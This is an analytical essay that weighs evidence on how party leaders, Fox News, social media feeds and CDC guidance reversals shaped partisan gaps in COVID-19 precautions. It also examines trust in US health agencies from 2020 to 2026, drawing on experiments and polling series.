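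The earlier gap in distancing may still have caused deaths. Distancing protects other people too, so researchers can miss its benefits when they compare neighbours. A Republican who went to a crowded bar in 2020 could infect a Democrat in the same town, and if the Democrat died, the death would count on the Democratic side. The benefits of vaccination are clearer in comparisons of individuals because it mainly protects the person who gets it, at least against death.

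### Cues from party leaders

Most people cannot judge for themselves how a new virus spreads, so it is reasonable for them to watch what a politician they trust says and does. If that politician seems relaxed, supporters may relax too. On 3 April 2020, Trump announced the CDC's new advice to wear cloth face coverings and added that he did not expect to wear one himself. Nothing in that remark was false, but his supporters could easily take it to mean that masks were unnecessary.

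The best-known test of this mechanism comes from Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro joined street demonstrations in March 2020 and, later that month, dismissed the danger of the virus in a televised address. *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2023) used phone locations to compare distancing in places that had voted for him and places that had not, before and after these events. Distancing fell in the places that had voted for him relative to the others.

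The comparison removes any lasting difference between the two groups of places, but it assumes that their distancing would otherwise have followed the same path. That is less certain in a month when the outbreak and local rules were both changing quickly. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effect of a leader's cue from that of misinformation, because Bolsonaro made misleading claims about the disease too. The effect was stronger in places with more local media or active Twitter accounts, so platforms may have helped spread his message, although it originated with him and television also spread it.

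*Political orientation and adherence to social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Barbieri and Bonini, 2021) found less distancing in Italian provinces that leaned towards the far right and more in provinces that supported the governing parties. In the United States, by contrast, the president's supporters distanced less. General distrust of government can't easily explain both patterns. They fit better with the idea that people followed the politicians they supported, although neither study of voting patterns tests that directly.

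Leaders' cues also do not fully explain the party gap. It persisted after Trump changed his position in mid-March and advised Americans to avoid groups of more than ten. His later messages were mixed, and by then people may have associated caution with the other party. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a study of 6,383 American adults in which party predicted how threatened people felt and whether they supported restrictions better than losing a job or wages did.

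### Whether social media caused the division

Even if leaders and television hosts turned the parties against each other over the virus, social media might have helped make supporters so ready to follow them. Researchers have tested this by paying people to stop using social media and then measuring their polarization. They usually distinguish disagreement over policies from affective polarization, which is dislike of people in the other party.

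For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 congressional elections. The users' views on policy became somewhat less polarized, but they also knew less about the news, and their dislike of the other party did not clearly fall. Academics ran a larger experiment with Facebook's parent company, Meta, before the 2020 presidential election and found no significant effect on polarization over policy or on dislike of the other party.

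In the same project, researchers left people on the platforms but changed their feeds for about three months. One experiment showed Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by engagement. Others removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds or reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources. The changes greatly altered what people saw but had no measurable effect on polarization. The chronological feeds also contained more material from untrustworthy sources.

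Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that the experiment with chronological feeds used a comparison feed that Meta had altered. Emergency measures around the election had reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in Meta's standard ranking, so the experiment may have made its usual software look better than it was. The objection matters most for the finding about untrustworthy sources. It is less damaging to the results on polarization, because the experiments still changed people's feeds substantially.

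A more basic limitation is that these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while their friends, favourite journalists and members of Congress all stayed online. If social media polarized the country by rewarding angry politicians, someone who left Facebook for six weeks would still have lived in a polarized country. Three months may also be too short to undo the effects of ten years of use.

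Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that polarization since the 1990s had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet and social media least. This is hard to reconcile with social media being the main direct cause. Cable television fits the pattern better, since older people watch much more of it. Social media could still have affected older people indirectly, through politicians and broadcasters who adapted to it.

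Newer experiments on X suggest that how a feed ranks posts can have some effect on political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension during the 2024 campaign to show people more or fewer posts expressing hostility towards the other party. Within ten days, people who saw more of these posts felt about two points colder towards that party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about two points warmer. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some issues, but not more hostile to the other party. Switching to the chronological feed did not have the opposite effect, apparently because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.

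That asymmetry weakens the reassuring results from 2020. An experiment that takes social media away measures how quickly its effects fade, and the original effect may have been larger. But the newer results are modest and come from a different platform and time. None of these experiments measured whether people wore masks or stayed at home.

### What share of the gap belongs to the platforms

Researchers can't give a defensible percentage for social media's contribution to the party divide over masks and distancing. Nobody has measured well enough how much relevant content Republicans and Democrats each saw on the platforms, or how much it changed their behaviour.

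Even the television studies don't show how much of the gap between the parties was due to Fox News. The natural experiment compared areas whose viewing differed by roughly a tenth, so it can't show what would have happened without the channel. If each 10% of viewing lowered staying at home by 0.76 points, a straight-line extrapolation would give a gain of 7.6 points in an average area with no Fox News, but that goes far beyond the differences the experiment measured. It is also unclear whether the effect differed by party. Simonov and colleagues found the strongest effects in the most Democratic markets in their 2020 analysis, whereas Ash and colleagues found similar effects on movement in Democratic and Republican counties. If Fox News made people in both parties equally less careful, it would have caused deaths without widening the gap between them.

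The vaccine part of the gap has the same problem. The estimate that Facebook links prevented up to 3 million vaccinations is not broken down by party. In Pierri and colleagues' county data, misinformation on Twitter was associated with hesitancy mainly in Democratic counties. If the misinformation caused that hesitancy, it would have narrowed the gap by making Democratic counties more like Republican ones.

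Platforms probably contributed little directly to the party gap in precautions. The gap was visible by the third week of March 2020, when leaders and broadcasters had already taken opposing positions, and most experiments find that changing people's social media use has little short-term effect on polarization. The indirect contribution is much less certain. Platforms let Trump and Bolsonaro reach their supporters at any hour, and over many years may have rewarded politicians who turned every subject into a contest between parties. Experiments on individual users cannot measure these indirect effects, because there is no version of the United States without social media to use as a comparison.

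## What health agencies said, and how their errors affected trust

Like politicians and broadcasters, health agencies gave people reasons to doubt official advice. The agencies made confident statements that they later had to take back. If those reversals greatly reduced trust in the agencies, then the agencies caused some of the damage usually attributed to social media.

### The reversal on masks

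On 27 February 2020 the CDC tweeted that it did "not currently recommend" masks as protection against the new virus, as Ramjee, Pollack and colleagues (2023) recount in *Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic*. Two days later Surgeon General Jerome Adams tweeted that people should stop buying masks, saying that they were not effective in protecting the general public and that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them.

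On 3 April the CDC changed its advice and recommended cloth face coverings in places such as grocery shops, where people could not easily keep their distance. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* (2020) cited recent studies showing that people without symptoms could pass on the virus. The agency still asked the public to leave surgical masks and N95 respirators to health workers. Adams defended the earlier advice as based on the best evidence available at the time, according to Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends*.

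That explanation is partly right. If only people who feel ill can spread a virus, they can stay at home and healthy people have little reason to cover their faces. But by late February, tests on the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship quarantined in Japan, had found hundreds of infected people who had no symptoms when tested. The results made it a serious possibility, though they did not prove, that such people could infect others. Adams did not allow for that possibility in his message.

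The other reason was the shortage of medical masks. Ramjee and colleagues report that CDC officials thought discouraging masks might prevent hoarding and save supplies for hospitals. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said in June 2020 that concern about supplies had influenced the early advice. Officials could have told people that nobody knew how much masks would help the public, and asked them to go without so that nurses could have them. Instead, they said that masks did not work for the public, which made the request sound like a scientific finding.

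Politics also affected the new advice. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2020), an unnamed federal official said that the CDC had wanted to stress that masks could help people in every part of the country, but that the White House insisted on emphasising areas with widespread transmission.

### Overstated claims about vaccines

When the Food and Drug Administration authorised Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, it said there was no evidence yet that the vaccine stopped people from passing on the virus. The main trial had counted people who fell ill, so it could miss infections without symptoms.

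On 29 March 2021, the CDC published better evidence from a study of 3,950 health workers and other frontline staff who took weekly tests. Full vaccination with an mRNA vaccine reduced infections by 90%. That evening the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, told the news channel MSNBC that the agency's data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". Within days, a CDC spokesman said she had been speaking broadly and that it was still unclear whether vaccinated people could spread the virus.

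Walensky had described a large reduction in infections as a complete one. If 100 million people would have had 2 million infections without a vaccine, a vaccine that prevents 90% of them still leaves 200,000, enough for many people to know somebody who caught the virus after vaccination. President Biden went further in July, when he told a televised town hall that vaccinated people would not get COVID-19. By then Delta was infecting vaccinated people more often than earlier variants had.

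Some people later cited this kind of gap as a reason for their doubts. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 763 vaccine-hesitant residents of Germany in the winter of 2022–23. About 35% said that what politicians and scientists told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines. Many of them complained most about the contrast between the advertised 90% effectiveness and the number of vaccinated people they saw becoming infected. The respondents were already hesitant and were answering from memory, and some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons.

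Wegwarth and colleagues also describe how Fauci gradually raised his public estimate of the vaccination rate needed for herd immunity (the point at which an epidemic can no longer sustain itself) from 60–70% to as high as 85%. He later explained that his earlier figures had partly reflected what he thought the public was ready to hear. Unlike an honest mistake, an estimate that the speaker did not believe when he gave it cannot be excused by new evidence.

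### Mask guidance in May and July 2021

On 13 May 2021 the CDC announced that fully vaccinated people could stop wearing masks in most places, including indoors. The evidence for this was fairly good. The vaccines were preventing most infections, cases were falling, and Delta, which was causing a huge wave in India, was still rare in the United States. But only a little over a third of Americans were fully vaccinated, and shops had no easy way to tell who they were, so unvaccinated people could stop wearing masks too.

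On 27 July the CDC asked vaccinated people to wear masks indoors again in areas with substantial or high transmission. It had data from an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, where about three-quarters of the 469 recorded cases among state residents were in fully vaccinated people. Tests found similar amounts of viral genetic material in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, which suggested that both might be contagious. The agency did not publish these data until 30 July, so outside scientists could not check its reasons when it announced the change.

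Much of this reversal was a response to a change in the virus. The CDC made a mistake in May by telling vaccinated people they could stop wearing masks without clearly saying what would make masks necessary again. By February 2022 Walensky was saying that people could take a break from masks when levels of the virus were low and "reach for them again" if things got worse. If she had presented the May announcement that way, the July advice would have looked much less like a retreat.

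### Why a confident mistake should cost more trust

When an official statement proves wrong, people learn about the speaker as well as the subject, and how much they learn about the speaker depends on how sure the speaker sounded. Rain is only weak evidence against a forecaster who gave a 70% chance of sun, but it is stronger evidence against one who promised sun.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Imagine that someone thinks there is an 80% chance that an agency is careful and a 20% chance that it is careless. A careful agency is wrong in 5% of the statements it presents as certain, and a careless one in 40%. After one such statement fails, the chance that the agency is careful becomes:

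*(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 33%*

Now suppose the agency had called the claim only 70% likely. A careful agency would be wrong about such claims 30% of the time. If a careless agency would still be wrong 40% of the time, the same error lowers the chance that the agency is careful only from 80% to 75%.

The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that people remember how the agency qualified its statement. It also leaves out the immediate harm that hedging could do if people ignore uncertain advice in an emergency. An agency could then protect its reputation while more people die. Researchers have therefore tested both what people do when they first hear an uncertain statement and how they react when it proves wrong.

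### Experiments on admitting uncertainty

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment conducted in November 2020 with 328 British adults. Half read an announcement from a government representative saying that a new vaccine was 60% effective and would allow the government to lift restrictions. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure and that restrictions might end. Everyone then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

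After the announcement, the two groups were equally willing to get vaccinated and trusted the representative equally. After the bad news, trust and willingness both fell further among those who had read the confident version, by about a third of a standard deviation. This group ended up with clearly lower trust, but the final difference in willingness to get vaccinated was smaller and could have been due to chance.

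The uncertain announcement helped even though 40% was outside the range it had given. This suggests that people gave the representative credit for admitting doubt, and did not only judge whether the number was right. But the confident announcement also made a firmer promise about ending restrictions, so some people may have been reacting to that.

In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns isolated the effect of a numerical range more cleanly. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 UK residents estimates of either a vaccine's effectiveness or its safety. Everyone in each group saw the same central figure, but some also saw a range around it, with or without an explanation. An update then gave a result at the bad end of that range. Adding the range did not reduce willingness to get vaccinated at first, and after disappointing news about effectiveness, people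 who had seen the range were more willing to get vaccinated than those who had not. The effect for safety was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant. The study measured confidence in the vaccine rather than trust in the people describing it, so it supports only part of the argument about trust.

An American trial had a less clear result. In *Randomized controlled trial*, Mendoza and D’Agostino McGowan (2022) gave 596 adults fictional advice not to clean their mobile phones every day. Half also read that the advice was based on a study of landline phones. Both groups then read that tests on mobile phones had found a benefit from daily cleaning, and that officials now recommended it.

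| Attitude to cleaning before the trial | Accepted the new advice after a bare statement | Accepted it after disclosed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Already likely to clean daily | 93.4% | 82.1% |
| Less likely to clean daily | 55.0% | 66.8% |

The fall in the first row is based on only 154 people, and the range of plausible effects includes zero. The rise in the second row is more reliable. The disclosure also made people less willing to accept the original advice, although this may be because a study of landline phones is an obviously poor basis for advice about mobiles.

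Mendoza and D'Agostino McGowan apply their result to masks. In mid-March 2020, only 12% of Americans in one survey said they wore a mask to protect themselves. If that 12% had responded like the people in the first row, and the other 88% like those in the second, admitting uncertainty in the early advice would have raised acceptance of the April recommendation by about 9 percentage points. This is a large extrapolation from phone cleaning, but it shows why the effect on people not yet following the advice could matter most.

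Disclosing bad news is different from admitting uncertainty, and Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested its effects on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. People who read openly negative facts about a vaccine were less willing to take it but trusted health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness to get vaccinated, and it lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen explained that people who sense that an authority is being vague suspect it of misleading them. An official who wants as many vaccinations as possible this month therefore has a reason to play down a side effect, but vagueness is a poor way to do it.

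*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments comparing persuasive texts with balanced ones. The first, in April 2021, recruited 2,928 unvaccinated British adults. Some read a persuasive text about the vaccines adapted from the National Health Service's website, and others read a balanced one that gave side effects, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. Readers trusted the two texts about equally (5.28 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one on a seven-point scale) and were equally willing to get vaccinated. People who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more. In the second experiment, about nuclear power, the persuasive text increased support for the technology more, even though readers trusted it less.

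In all these experiments, any disappointing news followed within minutes and came from new research, the vaccine's manufacturer or the health officials themselves. During the pandemic it came weeks or months later, often from commentators who wanted to discredit the CDC. By then, people might have forgotten a caveat, or opponents might have quoted it as proof that officials knew nothing. The studies give moderately good evidence that honest caveats protect trust, but they cannot show how much trust the CDC would have kept by giving such caveats.

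Agencies can also do harm by expressing doubt where the evidence is settled. In November 2025 the CDC changed its long-standing statement that vaccines do not cause autism to emphasise that a link could not be ruled out. Psychologists led by the University of Vienna tested the new wording on 2,989 American adults. It encouraged vaccine hesitancy and mistrust, according to BNITM, a tropical medicine institute in Hamburg. Robert Böhm, who led the study, said in remarks published by LISAvienna that officials should put any uncertainty in the context of all the research and still give a clear recommendation.

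### Whether people still listened to the CDC

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the CDC's name still influenced people after the mask reversal, as part of ten experiments with 85,191 Americans. If the reversal had destroyed the agency's authority, its name should have had no effect by 2021, or have put Republicans off. Participants answered a question about who should wear masks indoors, and half of them saw "Following CDC recommendations" added to the answer that matched the agency's current advice. In other experiments, participants read an endorsement or some facts and then said how likely they were to get a vaccine or booster.

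| Message | Date and people asked | Change in support or intention |
|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a vaccine | October 2020, all adults | −9 points |
| Fauci endorses a vaccine | October 2020, all adults | +5.5 points |
| Biden endorses the vaccine | Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults | −10 points |
| Obama endorses the vaccine | Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults | −11 points |
| CDC advises masks only for the unvaccinated | June 2021, all adults | +6 points |
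| CDC advises masks for everyone | September 2021, all adults | +1.5 points |
| Facts about a winter surge and boosters | Late 2022, vaccinated adults without a booster | +8 points |

Trump's endorsement discouraged Democrats and somewhat encouraged strong Republicans. The CDC's name, by contrast, had a similar effect on supporters of both parties. Baxter-King and colleagues found no sign of a partisan backlash against the agency in either mask experiment, more than a year after its first reversal.

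The gain in support from the CDC label fell from 6 points in June to 1.5 in September, partly because fewer people were left to persuade. Support for the recommended rule was already 68% in September, compared with 24% in June. As a share of the people who did not already support the rule, the gain was about 8% in June and 5% in September. The July reversal might explain the remaining difference, but the September rule was also more demanding, and many of the people still unpersuaded may have made up their minds by then.

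The experiments have other limits. When one of three answers has an official label, people may choose it because it looks correct, and people who agree with a rule in a survey may still not wear a mask. The researchers also did not register their analyses in advance. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the reversals had left the CDC unable to influence Republicans.

### The dispute over *In Covid's Wake*

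Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, make a much broader accusation in their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They argue that officials misled the public about how strong the evidence for lockdowns was and gave too little weight to the harm lockdowns could do. Pandemic plans written before 2020 had included serious doubts about long closures, yet governments soon presented closures as what science required. Macedo and Lee also find that, before vaccines became available, American states with stricter rules did not have clearly lower death rates.

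Critics dispute this reading of the evidence. States often imposed or kept strict rules because they had bad outbreaks, so a simple comparison between states would hide a benefit from the rules. New York had thousands of deaths from infections that spread before its stay-at-home order, while people in less strict states often stayed at home voluntarily. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that masks, distancing and other restrictions had reduced transmission, especially in combination. But most of the studies it reviewed were observational, and reduced transmission does not by itself show that closing schools did more good than harm.

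International comparisons don't settle the argument either. Sweden avoided a full lockdown and had fewer excess deaths over the whole pandemic than most European countries, but in 2020 it had far more than Norway or Finland. New Zealand kept deaths very low with strict border controls and lockdowns until most of its people were vaccinated, which was easier for a remote island country.

Macedo and Lee's second charge is that officials suppressed dissent. In October 2020 three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which called for protecting old and vulnerable people while others returned to normal life. Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health, privately called the three "fringe epidemiologists" and asked colleagues for a quick and devastating rebuttal. Critics of the book answer that most epidemiologists rejected the proposal because they thought it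 unworkable. The three scientists were also hardly silenced, since they met the US health secretary within days and appeared widely in the media.

The emails are good evidence that Collins wanted to discredit the proposal quickly, but not, on their own, that he prevented anyone from hearing it. Government pressure on platforms to remove posts would be a more serious form of suppression. Whether officials were honest is also a separate question from whether their policies worked. They could have been right to close schools in March 2020 and still have overstated how much they knew.

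### Old advice that kept circulating

Before social media, few people saw an agency's leaflet again once it was outdated. Now any user can repost an old statement, and engagement ranking may spread it widely. A screenshot may have no date, so readers can easily mistake last month's advice for today's. Opponents can also post the old and new statements side by side, so that people repeatedly see the same reversal presented as a reason to distrust the agency.

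This happened with masks. PolitiFact found a Facebook post from 27 April 2020, more than three weeks after the reversal, that still presented the CDC's earlier position as current. Whoever wrote it may have been honestly mistaken, because the CDC had given that advice. One post does not show how common the problem was.

Ramjee and colleagues analysed about 1.1 million tweets mentioning masks from March to June 2020, and another 320,000 from the spring of 2021. After the CDC recommended masks in April 2020, and again after it relaxed its advice in May 2021, the share of negative tweets rose and words that the researchers' software associates with trust became less common. The software could not distinguish criticism of the CDC from criticism of a shop or of people without masks. In 2020, mask tweets were also no more likely to be negative than other tweets about COVID-19.

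Their study cannot measure how far old statements spread because it excluded retweets. Researchers would need to follow the CDC's February tweet and its copies, count how many people saw them after 3 April, and compare that with views of the new advice. They would then need to test whether people who saw the old statement trusted the agency less than similar people who did not. Screenshots would be the hardest copies to track because they have no link to the original post.

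## Why trust in health agencies fell between 2020 and 2026

Agency errors, hostile posts and party conflict were all present in 2020, and each could have lowered trust in the CDC. Polls help separate these causes because they show when trust fell and among which party's supporters. They also show a second fall, in 2025 and 2026, under very different conditions.

### Two series of polls

KFF, an American health policy research organisation, has asked people since March 2020 how much they trust the CDC to provide reliable information. The table shows the share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", from KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025) and other KFF polls.

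| Date | Subject of the question | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Coronavirus | 85% | – | 90% |
| September 2020 | Coronavirus | 67% | – | about 60% |
| September 2023 | Vaccines | 63% | 88% | 40% |
| September 2025 | Vaccines | 50% | 64% | about 40% |
| January 2026 | Vaccines | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| Mid-2026 | Health information | 51% | 58% | 49% |

KFF changed the subject of its question about trust in the CDC twice, and *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust* (Hamel and Kearney, 2026) includes a warning on KFF's chart about the wording. Someone who trusts the CDC on hand-washing may doubt it on vaccines, so part of the drop between 2020 and 2023 could come from the new question. The rise to 51% in 2026 probably isn't a recovery either, since KFF describes trust in the CDC for health information as steady since January.

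The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health runs the other long series, which began later and looks quite different. Its partners now include the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity. Their report *One Year In* (2026) puts trust in the CDC's health recommendations at 74% in February 2022, 77% and 78% in two polls in 2023, 77% in March 2025, and 50% a year later.

The Harvard series starts in 2022, so it misses the fall in trust in 2020. It also gave much higher figures than KFF in 2023, when both were running. Some of the difference arises because Harvard asks about advice "to improve health in general", while KFF was asking about vaccines. But a gap remained when the subjects were almost the same. In June 2023, 66% of people told KFF that they trusted the CDC to make the right recommendations on health, according to SSRS (2025), the firm that carried out the poll. Harvard got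 77% a month later. The answer options may account for much of this remaining gap, because Harvard counts people who trust the agency "somewhat", which seems easier to agree to than KFF's "a fair amount".

In early 2026 the two series nearly agreed on the total and disagreed completely about the parties.

| | Harvard, March 2025 | Harvard, March 2026 | KFF, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 50% | 47% |
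| Democrats | 92% | 34% | 55% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% | 46% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% | 43% |

According to Harvard, Republicans now trusted the CDC twice as much as Democrats did. According to KFF, Democrats still trusted it more.

The order of Harvard's questions is one likely reason. In *A View from 100 Days* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 2025), the trust question came near the start, before any mention of Donald Trump. In 2026 the pollsters first asked people how much they had trusted the CDC before Trump took office, then whether his appointees had made them trust federal health agencies more or less. In *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center, says this order makes partisan answers more likely. A Democrat who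 has just said that Trump's appointees lowered their trust may feel bound to choose a low score next. Trust in state health departments also fell in the Harvard poll, from 80% to 66%, although Trump's appointees do not run them. Distrust of federal agencies may have spread to state ones, or the earlier questions may have lowered every answer that followed.

Answers could also depend on what the question is about, because a Republican may welcome the new leadership's general health advice but still doubt what the CDC says about vaccines.

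Another poll suggests that Democrats did lose trust, but by less than Harvard's 58 points. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* reports an Axios/Ipsos survey on federal advice about childhood vaccines. Between June 2025 and March 2026, trust fell from 81% to 66% among Democrats and from 69% to 63% among Republicans. All three series show Democrats losing trust after the change of government, but they differ on how much Democrats lost and whether Republicans gained any.

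### What the timing of the first fall suggests

In KFF's polls, Republicans' trust in the CDC dropped by 50 points between March 2020 and September 2023. About 30 points of that drop had occurred by September 2020 (Undark, 2020). No vaccine existed yet, and the CDC had not yet overstated its claims about vaccines or made its mask reversals of 2021. Those later errors can explain at most the other 20 points, some of which may come from the change in the polls' wording.

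The size of the early fall is less certain than its timing. KFF found a 16-point drop among all adults between April and September 2020. The Hill's *Polls show trust in scientific, political institutions eroding* reports that a survey by researchers at four universities found a smaller drop, from 87% in April to nearly 80%.

The mask reversal of 3 April 2020 came early enough to have caused the first drop. Hamilton and Safford (2021), in *Elite Cues and the Rapid Decline of Trust in Science Agencies*, surveyed people in New Hampshire before and after the reversal, so their results can be used to check whether it did. They asked whether people trusted, didn't trust or were unsure about "science agencies such as the Centers for Disease Control" as a source of information about the coronavirus.

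In the second half of March, 74% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats trusted the agencies. By mid-April, two weeks after the reversal, Republicans' trust had fallen only modestly. By late July it had dropped to 25%, while Democrats' trust had risen to 89%. If the reversal had been the main cause, trust should have fallen most in April, and some Democrats should have lost trust too.

Trump's statements fit the timing better. In late February he tweeted that the CDC was doing a great job. In April he publicly contradicted its director, who had warned of a difficult second wave. On 8 July he attacked the agency's guidelines for reopening schools as impractical and passed on a television host's accusation that the CDC was lying. Hamilton and Safford conclude that the probable cause was cues from political leaders, amplified by conservative media.

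That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on little data. The surveys covered one state, with 650 to 1,155 people in each, and no experiment varied what Republicans heard. Frustration with closed schools and businesses also grew between April and July, and may have grown faster among Republicans, so Trump may have been responding to his supporters' mood as well as shaping it.

The New Hampshire surveys also can't separate Trump's effect on trust from that of the platforms. He made several of these attacks on Twitter, where he had about 80 million followers, though television would have reported them anyway. The gap between the parties doesn't rule out social media as a cause either, since Republicans and Democrats followed different accounts and would have seen different posts about the CDC.

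The timing of the fall in trust from 2020 to 2022 is evidence against the idea that agency errors alone caused it, because Democrats lived through the same errors and kept their trust. The timing is much less useful for dividing the blame between politicians and platforms, which were working together.

### The second fall

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and put Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in charge of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC. Kennedy is one of the twelve people named in *The Disinformation Dozen*. Democrats' trust in the CDC on vaccines fell from 88% in 2023 to 70% by April 2025, according to CIDRAP's *US poll finds shifting vaccine trust amid health agency overhauls*. Republicans' trust rose from 40% to 51% over the same period, but it was back near 40% in KFF's later polls.

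In late August 2025 the administration fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, after less than a month in the job, and at least four other senior officials resigned. In January 2026 it cut the number of diseases for which it recommends vaccinating all children. Together with changes that began the previous October, this brought the number from 17 down to 11 (KFF, 2026). Hepatitis B, flu and COVID-19 vaccines were among those that lost the universal recommendation, while measles and polio vaccines kept it. A federal judge in Boston later temporarily blocked the changes.

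Kennedy predicted that the new schedule would rebuild trust. Among people who had heard about it, 53% told KFF that it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said more. But most of the fall in trust came before the announcement. Trust among Democrats fell 24 points between September 2023 and September 2025, and another nine by January. The size of that last drop is uncertain because the January poll had a margin of error of about six points for each party. The change of leadership and the months of upheaval that followed explain more of the fall than the schedule does.

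Social media is a poor explanation for this second fall. Americans used the same platforms throughout 2022, 2023 and 2024, when the Harvard figure barely moved. Meta did announce in January 2025 that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. More unchecked posts against vaccines might have lowered trust in general, but they would not explain why Republicans' trust rose that spring while Democrats' fell.

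The episode therefore shows that a change in leadership can make an agency lose a great deal of trust within a year, even without new technology. Conditions were different in 2020, so it doesn't show that platforms did little harm then. Platforms may also have contributed indirectly to the second fall, in a way no poll can measure, because Kennedy had built part of his following online before he gained power over the agencies.

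If an agency's advice gets worse, people protect themselves by trusting it less. Only 34% of Democrats in the 2026 Harvard poll trusted the CDC, but 96% said that routine childhood vaccines were safe. In the Axios/Ipsos survey, 35% of adults had more confidence in the vaccine guidelines of the American Academy of Pediatrics, a doctors' association, than in the CDC's, while 8% had more confidence in the CDC's. Many people seem to have moved their trust to another source that gives much the same advice as the CDC used to.

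Trust fell in doctors as well as in the CDC. Between June 2023 and January 2025, the share of adults who trusted their own doctor's recommendations fell from 93% to 85%, mostly among Republicans and independents. KFF suggests that this may reflect falling trust in professions generally. Neither the mask reversal nor Kennedy's appointment explains this drop very well.

### What people said about their reasons

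In February 2022, SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues asked 4,208 adults why they trusted or distrusted public health agencies (*Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19*, 2023). Harvard's figure of 74% comes from the same survey. Two of the nine researchers worked for the CDC, which helped to fund the work, though the interviewers did not tell respondents that health agencies were involved.

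About 42% of respondents trusted the CDC "a great deal" to give accurate information about COVID-19. Of these, 94% said they trusted it because it followed valid research, and 92% because it had the experts. Only 49% named its success in controlling the virus as a major reason, which suggests that an agency can keep people's trust through a bad epidemic.

Everyone else, including those who trusted the CDC "somewhat", chose from a list of possible reasons for not trusting it more.

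| Major reason for lower trust in the CDC | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Political influence on its advice and policies | 74% |
| Too many conflicting recommendations | 73% |
| Influence from private companies | 60% |
| Not doing enough to stop the spread | 35% |

About three-quarters of people with no trust at all also said that the CDC's restrictions had gone too far, and 57% said they didn't trust the government in general.

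These answers are consistent with the idea that politics and inconsistent advice lowered trust, but they are weak evidence of cause. SteelFisher and colleagues acknowledge that people can report only the reasons they recognise. Hardly anybody would say that misinformation had lowered their trust, because people who believe a false claim don't think of it as misinformation. Someone who has read fifty posts calling the CDC a political tool will probably answer "political influence", and the survey will record that belief but not where it came from. That person may also have turned against the agency because of their party and found reasons afterwards.

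The phrase can also mean opposite things. In October 2020, KFF's *Poll* (2020) found that most Americans thought Trump was intervening in the CDC's work on the coronavirus. By February 2022, a Republican might have been thinking of Biden's influence and a Democrat of Trump's. SteelFisher's team did not break the answers down by party, so we can't tell from their results how many people meant each.

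People may not report their own past trust accurately. In the 2026 Harvard poll, 52% of Republicans recalled trusting the CDC before Trump's second term. In March 2025, two months into that term, 63% had said they trusted it. Some Republicans may have gained trust in those two months, but independents also recalled less trust than they had reported in March 2025 (70% against 77%), as did Democrats by a small margin (90% against 92%).

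### Countries with the same platforms

Platform use does not appear to determine trust, because countries with similar social media use differ widely in how much people trust one another. Around 2021, roughly 40 to 50% of adults in Denmark, Britain and the United States got news from social media, according to the Reuters Institute's yearly surveys. In international surveys from 2017 and 2018, about 74% of Danes agreed that most people can be trusted, compared with about 40% of Britons and 37% of Americans. By the end of 2022, about 80% of Danes, 75% of Britons and 69% of Americans had completed the primary series of a COVID-19 vaccine.

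Denmark's health authorities also changed their advice in April 2021, when they stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine altogether because of rare blood clots. Denmark still vaccinated a larger share of its people than the United States did, so a prominent reversal doesn't necessarily ruin a vaccination campaign.

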